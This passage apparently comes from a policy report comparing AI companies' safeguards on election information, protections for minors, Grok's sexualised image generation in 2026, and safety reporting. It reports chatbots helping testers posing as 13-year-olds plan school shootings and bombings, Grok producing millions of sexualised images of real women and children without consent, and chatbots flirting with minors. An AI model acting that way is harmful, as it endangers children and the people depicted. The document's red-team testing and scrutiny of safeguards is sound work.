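| Anthropic | Send voters to TurboVote.org | Never linked to it |
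| Google | Restrict election answers | Consistently suggested a Google search |
| Meta | Direct people to authoritative sources | Linked to a federal government page every time |

ChatGPT failed to give the link even for "Where do I vote?", a question close to OpenAI's own example of one that should trigger it. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for the delay to its version, and OpenAI did not respond. Neither company had given a firm starting date, so each could argue that it had not yet broken a promise. But five months before the letter, Meta was the company whose redirect had been shown to work, and the officials would have had a stronger case if they had named it.

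The redirect did start working at some point. OpenAI reported after the election that about a million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before it. OpenAI did not publish the number of voting questions ChatGPT received, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them produced the link. The number of people who clicked it is also unknown.

A link also did not make the rest of an answer correct. Three days before Biden withdrew, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) put 77 questions about voting with a disability to five models, including ChatGPT-4. It found some deficiency in 61% of the answers and incorrect information in over a third. On 4 and 5 November, Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* tested chatbots on five false claims that were circulating about the election, such as one that Kentucky's voting machines would not let people select Trump.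 ChatGPT, which the officials had held up as the example, did not reliably debunk them. Perplexity, a rival chatbot, debunked all five, and Microsoft's Copilot debunked four even though it runs on OpenAI's technology.

The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, had taken roughly the right view in August. It called other companies' redirects "far from sufficient" but thought they compared well with X's conduct. The officials had named a safeguard that was better than nothing, but described OpenAI's promise as though it were an established practice. Critics can easily make this mistake when they rely on a company's announcement. The officials could have caught it with a few test questions.

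### From a link to a database

Both companies tied their safeguards to one election. Grok's notice referred specifically to the 2024 elections, so X would have had to rewrite or remove it afterwards. OpenAI promised to provide the CanIVote.org link through election day.

For the November 2026 midterms, OpenAI replaced the link with answers that drew on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles deadlines, polling places and registration rules with election officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows this information in the chat itself, with links to official sources for checking. Democracy Works also runs TurboVote.org, the website that Anthropic chose for Claude in 2024, though there is no sign that anyone had publicly pressed OpenAI to use a rival's partner. This is closer to a ratchet than anything that happened at X, because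 a voter who ignores the link now has a better chance of reading a correct answer.

States United's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. It reported that accuracy had improved, but that the two services pointed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The test took place before the Democracy Works data went live in the autumn.

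Grok's audience grew after the 2024 election because X opened the chatbot to non-paying users that December. Its later record on elections is uneven. Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* assessed its performance fairly favourably. However, Holyrood's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* reported that Grok generated a reply to an X user in November 2025 with the false claim that Trump had won the 2020 election.

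The most useful comparison of Grok with ChatGPT comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of six companies' models on questions about voting in ten states. For each state, the models were asked fifteen ordinary questions, on topics such as registration or postal votes, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims, for example about voting by noncitizens.

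On the leading questions, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 corrected the claim and pointed to a reliable source more than 90% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark did so for only 42% of the English questions, although Meta's chatbot had given the most dependable redirect in March 2024. On the 150 ordinary questions in English, GPT-5.5 gave a complete and accurate answer 89% of the time and Grok 66%. Two years after the letter, Grok had caught up with OpenAI at referring people to other sources, as the officials had requested, but was still well behind on the accuracy of its own answers.

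The letter may have had nothing to do with the high referral rate. X added its notice to the product as a line of text, but de la Fuente and colleagues tested Grok through an API, which does not necessarily include such additions. They also asked each question only once. Grok was about as accurate as three models from companies that had received no letter about a rival's redirect. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about the same, and Muse Spark 61%.

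A link to an official source also did not guarantee a good answer. In the same test, 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on the ordinary questions were to government websites, compared with only 38% of Gemini's, yet Gemini was nearly as accurate. Answers without citations were much worse, and only a third were complete. Models that look nothing up seem more dangerous to voters than models that consult unofficial websites.

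The largest study of the 2026 midterms, described in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), analyzed 151,872 answers from seven AI services and reached a similar conclusion about partnerships. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI both had partnerships with Democracy Works by then, so an official who looked for that safeguard would have learned little about which chatbot to trust. Both companies disputed parts of the findings.

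Error rates vary with the questions and the grading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. A single score from any of these tests would be weak evidence that one company is behind the others. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is more convincing because two separate teams found it with different questions.

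Grok was not among the seven services in the October study. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether X kept its notice after the 2024 election, though anyone with an X account could have run one by asking Grok where to vote.

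## Chatbots and minors: attorneys general, testers and ratings, 2025–2026

On 25 August 2025, a year after the election officials asked one company to copy one feature, 44 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to almost the whole chatbot industry about the safety of children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They did not ask any company to copy a feature. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under consumer-protection law, so even a vague letter from one carries some threat. The thirteen addressees included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several makers of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner. (Two of the thirteen, Luka and Replika, are the same business.)

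### A laggard but no model

Meta lagged behind its rivals. Reuters had obtained internal rules in which the company approved chatbots that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, and the attorneys general wrote in their letter that "Meta got it wrong". In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the coalition, explained that this was worse than an algorithm going astray, which a company can fix, because people at Meta had written a rule that allowed the behaviour. The letter also cited a lawsuit against Google over a chatbot that allegedly steered a teenager towards suicide, and another against Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters.

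The letter did not hold up any company as a model, although the attorneys general could have asked Meta to match Google. By August 2024 Google had a version of Gemini for teenagers with stricter content rules than the standard one. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, called it "low risk", according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). Common Sense Media later rated the same product "high risk", so the attorneys general would have regretted using it as a model.

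The attorneys general told the companies to "err on the side of child safety, always". Nobody can test whether a company has complied with that instruction, whereas a reporter could test Grok's election notice. A company also cannot satisfy it by completing a checklist, and the signatories kept their right to sue. They warned that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it", although the National Association of Attorneys General said in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

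Quartz reported that Meta called the role-play examples erroneous and said it had removed them. Meta did this after questions from Reuters and before the letter went out. In 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, Replika said that its product was for adults only and that it enforced "robust age-gating at sign-up", which answers the complaint only if it keeps children out.

Publicity aimed at Meta alone had also achieved little. In May 2025, 28 attorneys general wrote to the company about chatbots that held sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids*, one of the chatbots used the voice of the actor John Cena. Meta kept its rules on romantic role-play in place until August.

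A second, far more specific letter to the industry followed in December 2025. *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (HMP Global Events, 2026) reports 42 signatories. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, listed sixteen safeguards and gave companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Companies were to keep a warning permanently visible beside the chat box, let independent auditors examine their models, separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and suit answers to the user's age. The letter also listed deaths that news reports had linked to chatbots, including those of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California.

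The December letter named no rival as a model, and the example it cited for recalling a dangerous chatbot was the US government's checklist for recalling consumer products. For several of the sixteen demands, such as a public log of harmful answers and the company's corrections, the attorneys general might have struggled to find a developer that already complied. For protecting minors they had an obvious one. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s two weeks earlier, yet the letter listed it among the recipients and gave it no credit. (A later multistate letter, to xAI, concerned sexualised images made with Grok.)

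Two regulators compared companies less publicly. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited their use by minors. In October Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion services, including Character.AI and Nomi. A regulator that asks competitors the same questions can use one company's answers to judge another's excuses, much as yardstick regulation compares companies' costs. But the answers go to the regulator first, so the questions alone don't embarrass any particular company.

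### Ratings for parents

Common Sense Media published comparisons. Its testers pose as teenagers and hold both short and long conversations, where possible on accounts registered to a teenager with the protections switched on. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes the scoring. Each harm is graded on its severity and likely frequency, and the overall rating, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", is a judgement rather than an average. Even an "infrequent" harm makes a product unacceptable if it is severe. The current pass mark for clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%.

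| Product | Ratings for use by minors, in order |
|---|---|
| Claude | Minimal (August 2024), Moderate (by 2026) |
| Gemini for teenagers | Low (August 2024), High (2025) |
| ChatGPT | Moderate (2025), High (October 2025), Unacceptable (October 2026) |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable (2025) |
| Character.AI, Nomi, Replika | Unacceptable (April 2025) |
| Grok | Unacceptable (January 2026) |

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companion apps. James Steyer, the group's chief executive, said in a statement that Meta AI needed a complete rebuild because it missed signs of crisis and helped teenagers plan dangerous activities. Grok had a Kids Mode, but the group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found poor age verification and failing content moderation, and the group judged the risks unacceptable in every mode it tried.

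All three products with more than one rating got worse ratings over time, while their makers were adding protections. The most likely explanation is that the testing became more demanding, as testers learned to hold longer conversations and learned from deaths in the news what to look for. The change in ratings is therefore poor evidence either that the products became more dangerous or that public ratings made them safer. A scale on which most of the industry scores "high" or "unacceptable" also puts little competitive pressure on any company, since Meta, for example, can point out that ChatGPT now has the same rating.

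In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported on a side-by-side assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but all four still regularly failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people (Common Sense Media, 2025). They had improved in the area that lawsuits and news reports had covered most, much as the facial analysis companies had fixed gender labels and neglected age.

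### Ten chatbots and a boy of thirteen

The test most like a cross-company comparison came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and the bombing of synagogues. They first signalled an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the investigation came out on 11 March 2026 and covered more than 700 responses.

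Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reported that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of cases. Snapchat's My AI also refused most requests. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* put the average rate of discouragement across all ten at 12%. If each chatbot got the same number of questions, the nine other than Claude averaged about 5%.

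beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces a summary in which CCDH makes the feasibility argument outright: "The guardrails exist. Most companies are choosing not to use them." Claude's result is good evidence for this claim because it measures what a working product did, whereas the officials who wrote to Musk had relied on OpenAI's announcement. The gap between products that compete for the same users is more than 70 points, and differences in the testers' wording are unlikely to explain it.

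Claude is still an odd example to follow in protecting children, because Anthropic does not design it for under-18s. It has shown that a chatbot can recognise and discourage a would-be attacker of any age. But a company that wants teenagers as customers also needs parental alerts and a teenage mode, and Claude offers no example of how to run either.

Several companies replied that they had improved safety since December, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). Some of the improvements may be real, since three months passed between the tests and publication, but only repeating the same 18 scenarios could show whether they are. A disclaimer that a character is fictional is a weak defence when the character gives accurate information about weapons.

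In slides that Better Internet for Kids (2026) published, CCDH researchers who asked about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs got harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4. GPT-5 also offered a follow-up 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. These results suggest why repeating tests matters, since a company's chatbot can become less safe when the company replaces the model, even if it withdraws none of the safeguards it announced.

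### What the companies changed

The main changes for minors came quickly after August 2025, and most of them had several possible causes.

| Date | Company | Change | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | Google | Teenage version of Gemini with stricter content rules | Little public pressure over chatbots |
| August 2025 | Meta | Removed the rules that allowed romantic role-play with children | Questions from Reuters |
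| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls: linked accounts, Quiet Hours, alerts | A lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide |
| October 2025 | Meta | Announced that parents would be able to switch off chats with AI characters | Federal Trade Commission orders |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, a state investigation, a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Automatic age prediction | A plan it had announced in September |
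| January 2026 | Meta | Announced a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | Continuing litigation over young users |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Meta's settlement with the states, the same month |

Lawsuits and deaths explain OpenAI's first step, parental controls, better than the attorneys general's letter does. The parents of the 16-year-old from California sued on 26 August 2025, one day after the letter, and OpenAI announced the controls the following week. OpenAI's alerts told parents about suicide and self-harm, the subject of the lawsuit, whereas the letter was mostly about sexualised conversations and never mentioned alerts.

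Character.AI had been under pressure for a year. A wrongful-death suit in 2024 led several states to investigate it, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. On 28 October, senators introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors, and the company announced its restrictions the next day. It compared itself favorably with its competitors, claiming that the steps were in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

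Parental controls spread from OpenAI to Meta within a few weeks. Meta may have been matching OpenAI, but the two could also have acted independently, since both had received the same letter, were under orders from the Federal Trade Commission, and were in court over young users. The letters went to nearly every large developer, so there were no unaddressed companies to serve as a comparison group, as Amazon and Kairos had in the facial analysis audit. On this evidence, public comparison probably had less effect than litigation, although a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to look at what its rivals offer.

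The largest commitment came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction and required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and that OpenAI was making a similar appeal. Meta, which the attorneys general had named as the laggard a year earlier, had an obvious commercial reason to do this, since rivals without such restrictions could attract the teenagers it had to restrict.

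### Testing ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, prompts and settings for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had just tested the older version on teenage accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts, about half run before the launch and half after.

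This is close to the ideal of running the same outside test before and after a change. But OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September, and the testers did not run the same two rounds on a rival. They can therefore be more confident about how ChatGPT behaved after the launch than about what the teen mode caused.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, the kind of behaviour that had provoked the August 2025 letter, but it did less well with teenagers in distress. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts should be answered with a crisis hotline or similar help. After the launch, ChatGPT offered no such help in more than a quarter of such cases, and it missed the 95% pass mark on three of the five most serious harms. It also still talked like a friend when a user treated it as one, although under OpenAI's own rules for under-18s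 it should not imply that it has feelings.

The most disputed finding concerns alerts to parents. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and held conversations lasting five minutes to an hour in which a simulated teenager spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these conversations triggered an alert. The study's only four alerts went to parents linked to two accounts that had been used to discuss such topics for weeks. The Institute concluded that an alert depends more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

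OpenAI disputed this, telling ABC News that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the company said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and added the delay to its help page. The testers then found that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

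OpenAI's explanation therefore accounts for part of the failure, though the Institute doesn't say how many accounts fell on each side of the three-hour line. The theory about account history is also less certain than the Institute suggests, because the new accounts used the free version of ChatGPT and the two that triggered alerts were paid, which might explain the difference. Alerts may have become faster after the launch. The two before it arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it arrived within an hour. Four alerts are too few to prove anything, but it seems sensible for parents not to count on getting one.

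The Institute found a better safeguard in some mental health apps for teenagers, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media's earlier assessment, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, had recommended apps that involve licensed professionals as a safer model for the whole industry. Asking a company to involve professionals is much more demanding than asking it to link to a voting website. An app with clinicians on call has far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has over a billion a week, and the Institute accepts that some difference in method is reasonable. OpenAI could still respond as quickly without a phone call.

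The homework controls come closest to superficial compliance. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT does this by putting "@study" in front of each message, and a teenager who deletes the word gets ordinary ChatGPT. In the test, it then completed every assignment. Outside Study Hours, a reminder about the tutoring mode appeared in 91% of 80 trials, but ChatGPT did the homework in all of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. OpenAI presents such options as giving teenagers a say in how they learn. Its help page accurately describes Study Hours as a setting for how chats start, though a parent who hears the name would probably expect more than that.

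All of these protections depend on OpenAI knowing the user's age. The company estimates it from signals such as usage patterns, topics of conversation and hours of activity, because a child can enter a false birth date. The testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A cautious system might reasonably disregard one such remark, since adults also make jokes, but this one had many days of other signals. In addition, parental controls do nothing for teenagers whose parents never link an account.

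The Institute rated ChatGPT unacceptable for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it. OpenAI said it was "deeply committed to teen safety". ABC News pointed out that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it rates. In January 2026, Common Sense Media had announced that it and OpenAI would "join forces" on young people's safety. The money does not seem to have softened the rating, which is harsher than a funder might hope for.

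### Promises that states can take to court

On 14 October 2026, a week after that rating, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that they relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices and accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *Fortune* noted that the allegations may all predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states answered that it was far from clear the current version was any less dangerous. OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

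Lawsuits of this kind can make faking a safeguard riskier than omitting one, because a state can test a company's claim to offer parental alerts and challenge it in court. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less.

Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors went further than anything the larger companies did in 2025, but they may not last. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and put its business up for sale, including users' private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the court filing that forty attorneys general made in response. They were mostly concerned about the conversations, but they also objected that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

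The bankruptcy also makes it harder to cite Character.AI as proof that a company can afford such restrictions. Another developer could use the collapse as a reason to keep its own chatbots open to minors, although there is no evidence that the loss of teenage users caused it, and the company was also fighting lawsuits. The states have reserved the right to challenge any sale, so they could ask for a condition that binds the buyer to the restrictions.

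## Grok's sexualised images, 2026

xAI sold Grok partly on its loose image rules, which the election officials had not challenged in 2024. A complaint that Grok made pictures its rivals refused to make could therefore help advertise it. Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok digitally undress women and children in images posted publicly, on such a scale that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States got involved. X tightened the rules twice in a week, but the evidence suggests it was responding more to regulators than to its rivals' example.

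### A warning in August

xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode, on 4 August 2025. Ten days later fifteen advocacy groups asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate it. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), they quoted a reporter from The Verge, who had written that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora had safeguards against sexual content and celebrity deepfakes. Grok had given the same reporter topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

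The groups had named two rivals and a specific safeguard, though they addressed people who could prosecute xAI rather than xAI. They also noted that Grok already did not offer Spicy mode for real photographs uploaded by users. They warned that xAI could drop this limit at any moment and "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

xAI then made real photographs easier to alter. By the end of December anyone on X could tag Grok's account under somebody else's picture and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. A typical request was to put a woman in a bikini. On 31 December Musk shared Grok's picture of himself in one and commented "Perfect", according to the complaint in the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026). Five days later the advocates wrote again, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request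 for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). They blamed foreseeable choices by people at the company rather than an AI "gone rogue".

### Counting the images

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later published the test of chatbots and violent attacks, sampled 20,000 images at random from a slightly longer period and estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images of men, women and children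 in that time.

The larger figure includes anyone in underwear or swimwear, and neither method could establish who had consented. Some adult performers had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves. If only one in twenty of the 1.8 million images were made without consent, that would still be 90,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

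The most quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, was estimated from 101 pictures in the Center's sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share, with 2% of some 20,000 images showing people who looked 18 or younger, compared with about 0.5% in the Center's sample. The two figures don't conflict, because the 2% includes pictures that weren't sexualised.

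### A paywall, then a block

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, so the paywall reduced the harm, and paying users are probably easier to trace. But X was now charging for access to the same tool. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change had not stopped the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

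X went further on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The company said that users, paying or not, could no longer use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes the change to pressure from European regulators.

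About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account largely ignored requests for bikinis, which X had given as an example of what it would block, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which kept making sexual images in private.

### The same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama

The best comparison with other companies came from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026). Nine journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok, in invented scenarios, that the person pictured had not consented, and sometimes that the person was a victim of abuse.

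The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, Reuters reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests on 27 and 28 January, after Reuters had asked xAI for comment. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests chance could explain the drop, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. Across both rounds, Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times.

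The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, although Meta AI had been among the most helpful chatbots in the test on violent attacks.

In the test, the reporters stated that the subjects objected, which makes a request easy to recognise as abusive, so the rivals' refusals are weaker evidence about less obvious cases. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) reports that on 13 January eight US senators asked both X and other AI companies about "bikini" and "non-nude" images produced by their products, so the senators apparently did not assume that the rest of the industry had solved the problem.

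### California and the other states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in the week of the second restriction and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. A lawsuit is the likely next step if a company does not comply with such a letter. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, creating sexual images of minors, and helping others to do either. He cited the state's criminal law and its law on unfair business practices, and did not name any of xAI's rivals. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing.

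In a February interview with Reuters carried by The Standard, Bonta said his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He complained that xAI deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content. He added that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. California does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

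A coalition of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they wanted the company to delete the existing images, act against the users responsible and let people on X stop Grok from editing their pictures. They also wanted safeguards that did more than put the images behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*.

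The coalition urged xAI "to be a leader in this space" rather than pointing to OpenAI or Google. The Pennsylvania Attorney General called xAI an "industry pioneer and leader" that should set an example. This was generous, since xAI's competitors already refused such requests, but it may have been tactful because the attorneys general were also meeting with xAI at the time.

Baltimore sued in March under its consumer-protection ordinance, arguing that X and xAI had told users they prohibited nonconsensual sexual images while Grok was making them. Virginia and Oregon sued under similar state laws on 23 November. xAI had by then become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company.

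Virginia's lawsuit turned the comparison with rivals into a legal argument. According to Rankin, the state argued that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent users from making sexualised images, and that Musk's companies "declined to implement these safeguards". Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. It also calls X's January statements about the new restrictions false or misleading, because users could still make such images through the app and website. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Dan Rayfield said that the company had treated the missing protections as "a feature, not a bug".

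The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that sexual images of minors and explicit images made without consent had no place on X or in Grok.

### Britain, the European Union and Asia

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the second restriction (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom called the restriction "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

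The investigation has moved slowly since. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. That appears to leave out the separate app, where the problem had persisted. Ofcom also scheduled its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. By October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had reached no findings on Grok and had narrowed the case to illegal content. X had made immediate changes when Ofcom told it that some pornography was reaching accounts without an age check. That fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, but X's response shows that it can act quickly when contacted by a regulator with the power to fine it.

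The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced by X's fixes. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

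Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines acted faster, blocking Grok. But Malaysia and the Philippines settled for less, lifting their blocks after X announced its January restrictions. Reuters soon found in its test that Grok would still make sexualised images.

### What the rivals' refusals proved

The Reuters comparison is unlikely to have caused xAI's main changes, because X had announced both restrictions before Reuters published it. The August comparison came early enough to influence xAI, but the company expanded image editing afterwards. xAI answered Reuters' questions with the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies", but agreed to meet the attorneys general.

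Bad publicity may have done xAI very little harm, since the attention also brought people to the product. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. xAI also promoted Grok as willing to answer requests that other chatbots refuse, so pointing out that ChatGPT would refuse a request came close to repeating xAI's own marketing.

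The comparison was more useful as evidence that prevention was feasible. The same reporters gave Grok and three other products much the same requests. Grok complied with most of them and the others refused, a difference that blaming "bad actors" does not explain. Rivals may spend more on safety, and Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. But xAI was reportedly worth more than $200 billion and could have hired more.

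A prosecutor hardly needs a comparison with OpenAI to argue that xAI could have prevented many of the images, because xAI's own conduct is better proof. Grok Imagine had withheld Spicy mode from uploaded photographs in August, and in January X blocked most bikini requests on Grok's public account within days of deciding to. xAI could not dismiss these examples by arguing that a rival's technology or customers are different.

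Comparing xAI with its rivals adds more where the law is unclear. Reuters did not ask the chatbots for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the US law against intimate deepfakes might cover, so the pictures that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused to make may well have been legal. California's order concerned explicit images and minors, so it probably did not cover pictures of adults in bikinis. The 35 attorneys general asked xAI to stop those pictures as well, and the rivals' refusals would have supported that request better than the threat of prosecution could.

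X's restrictions were strictest where regulators had the most power, on public posts and in countries where the images were illegal. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, which should make it harder for a company to advertise looser image rules in Europe. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is the best answer while the Commission has yet to enforce the rules it already had in January.

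## Grok 4 and the missing safety reports of 2025

Reporters could see what Grok would draw by sending it photographs. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, because it takes specialists and often a version of the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's model card.

By 2025 the leading developers normally published a model card or system card with each new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Many had also promised to do so in two sets of voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and others pledged to report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments,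 which included assessing a model's risks before deploying it and reporting publicly on its capabilities. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but had not publicly joined the White House ones.

### Late and missing reports in spring 2025

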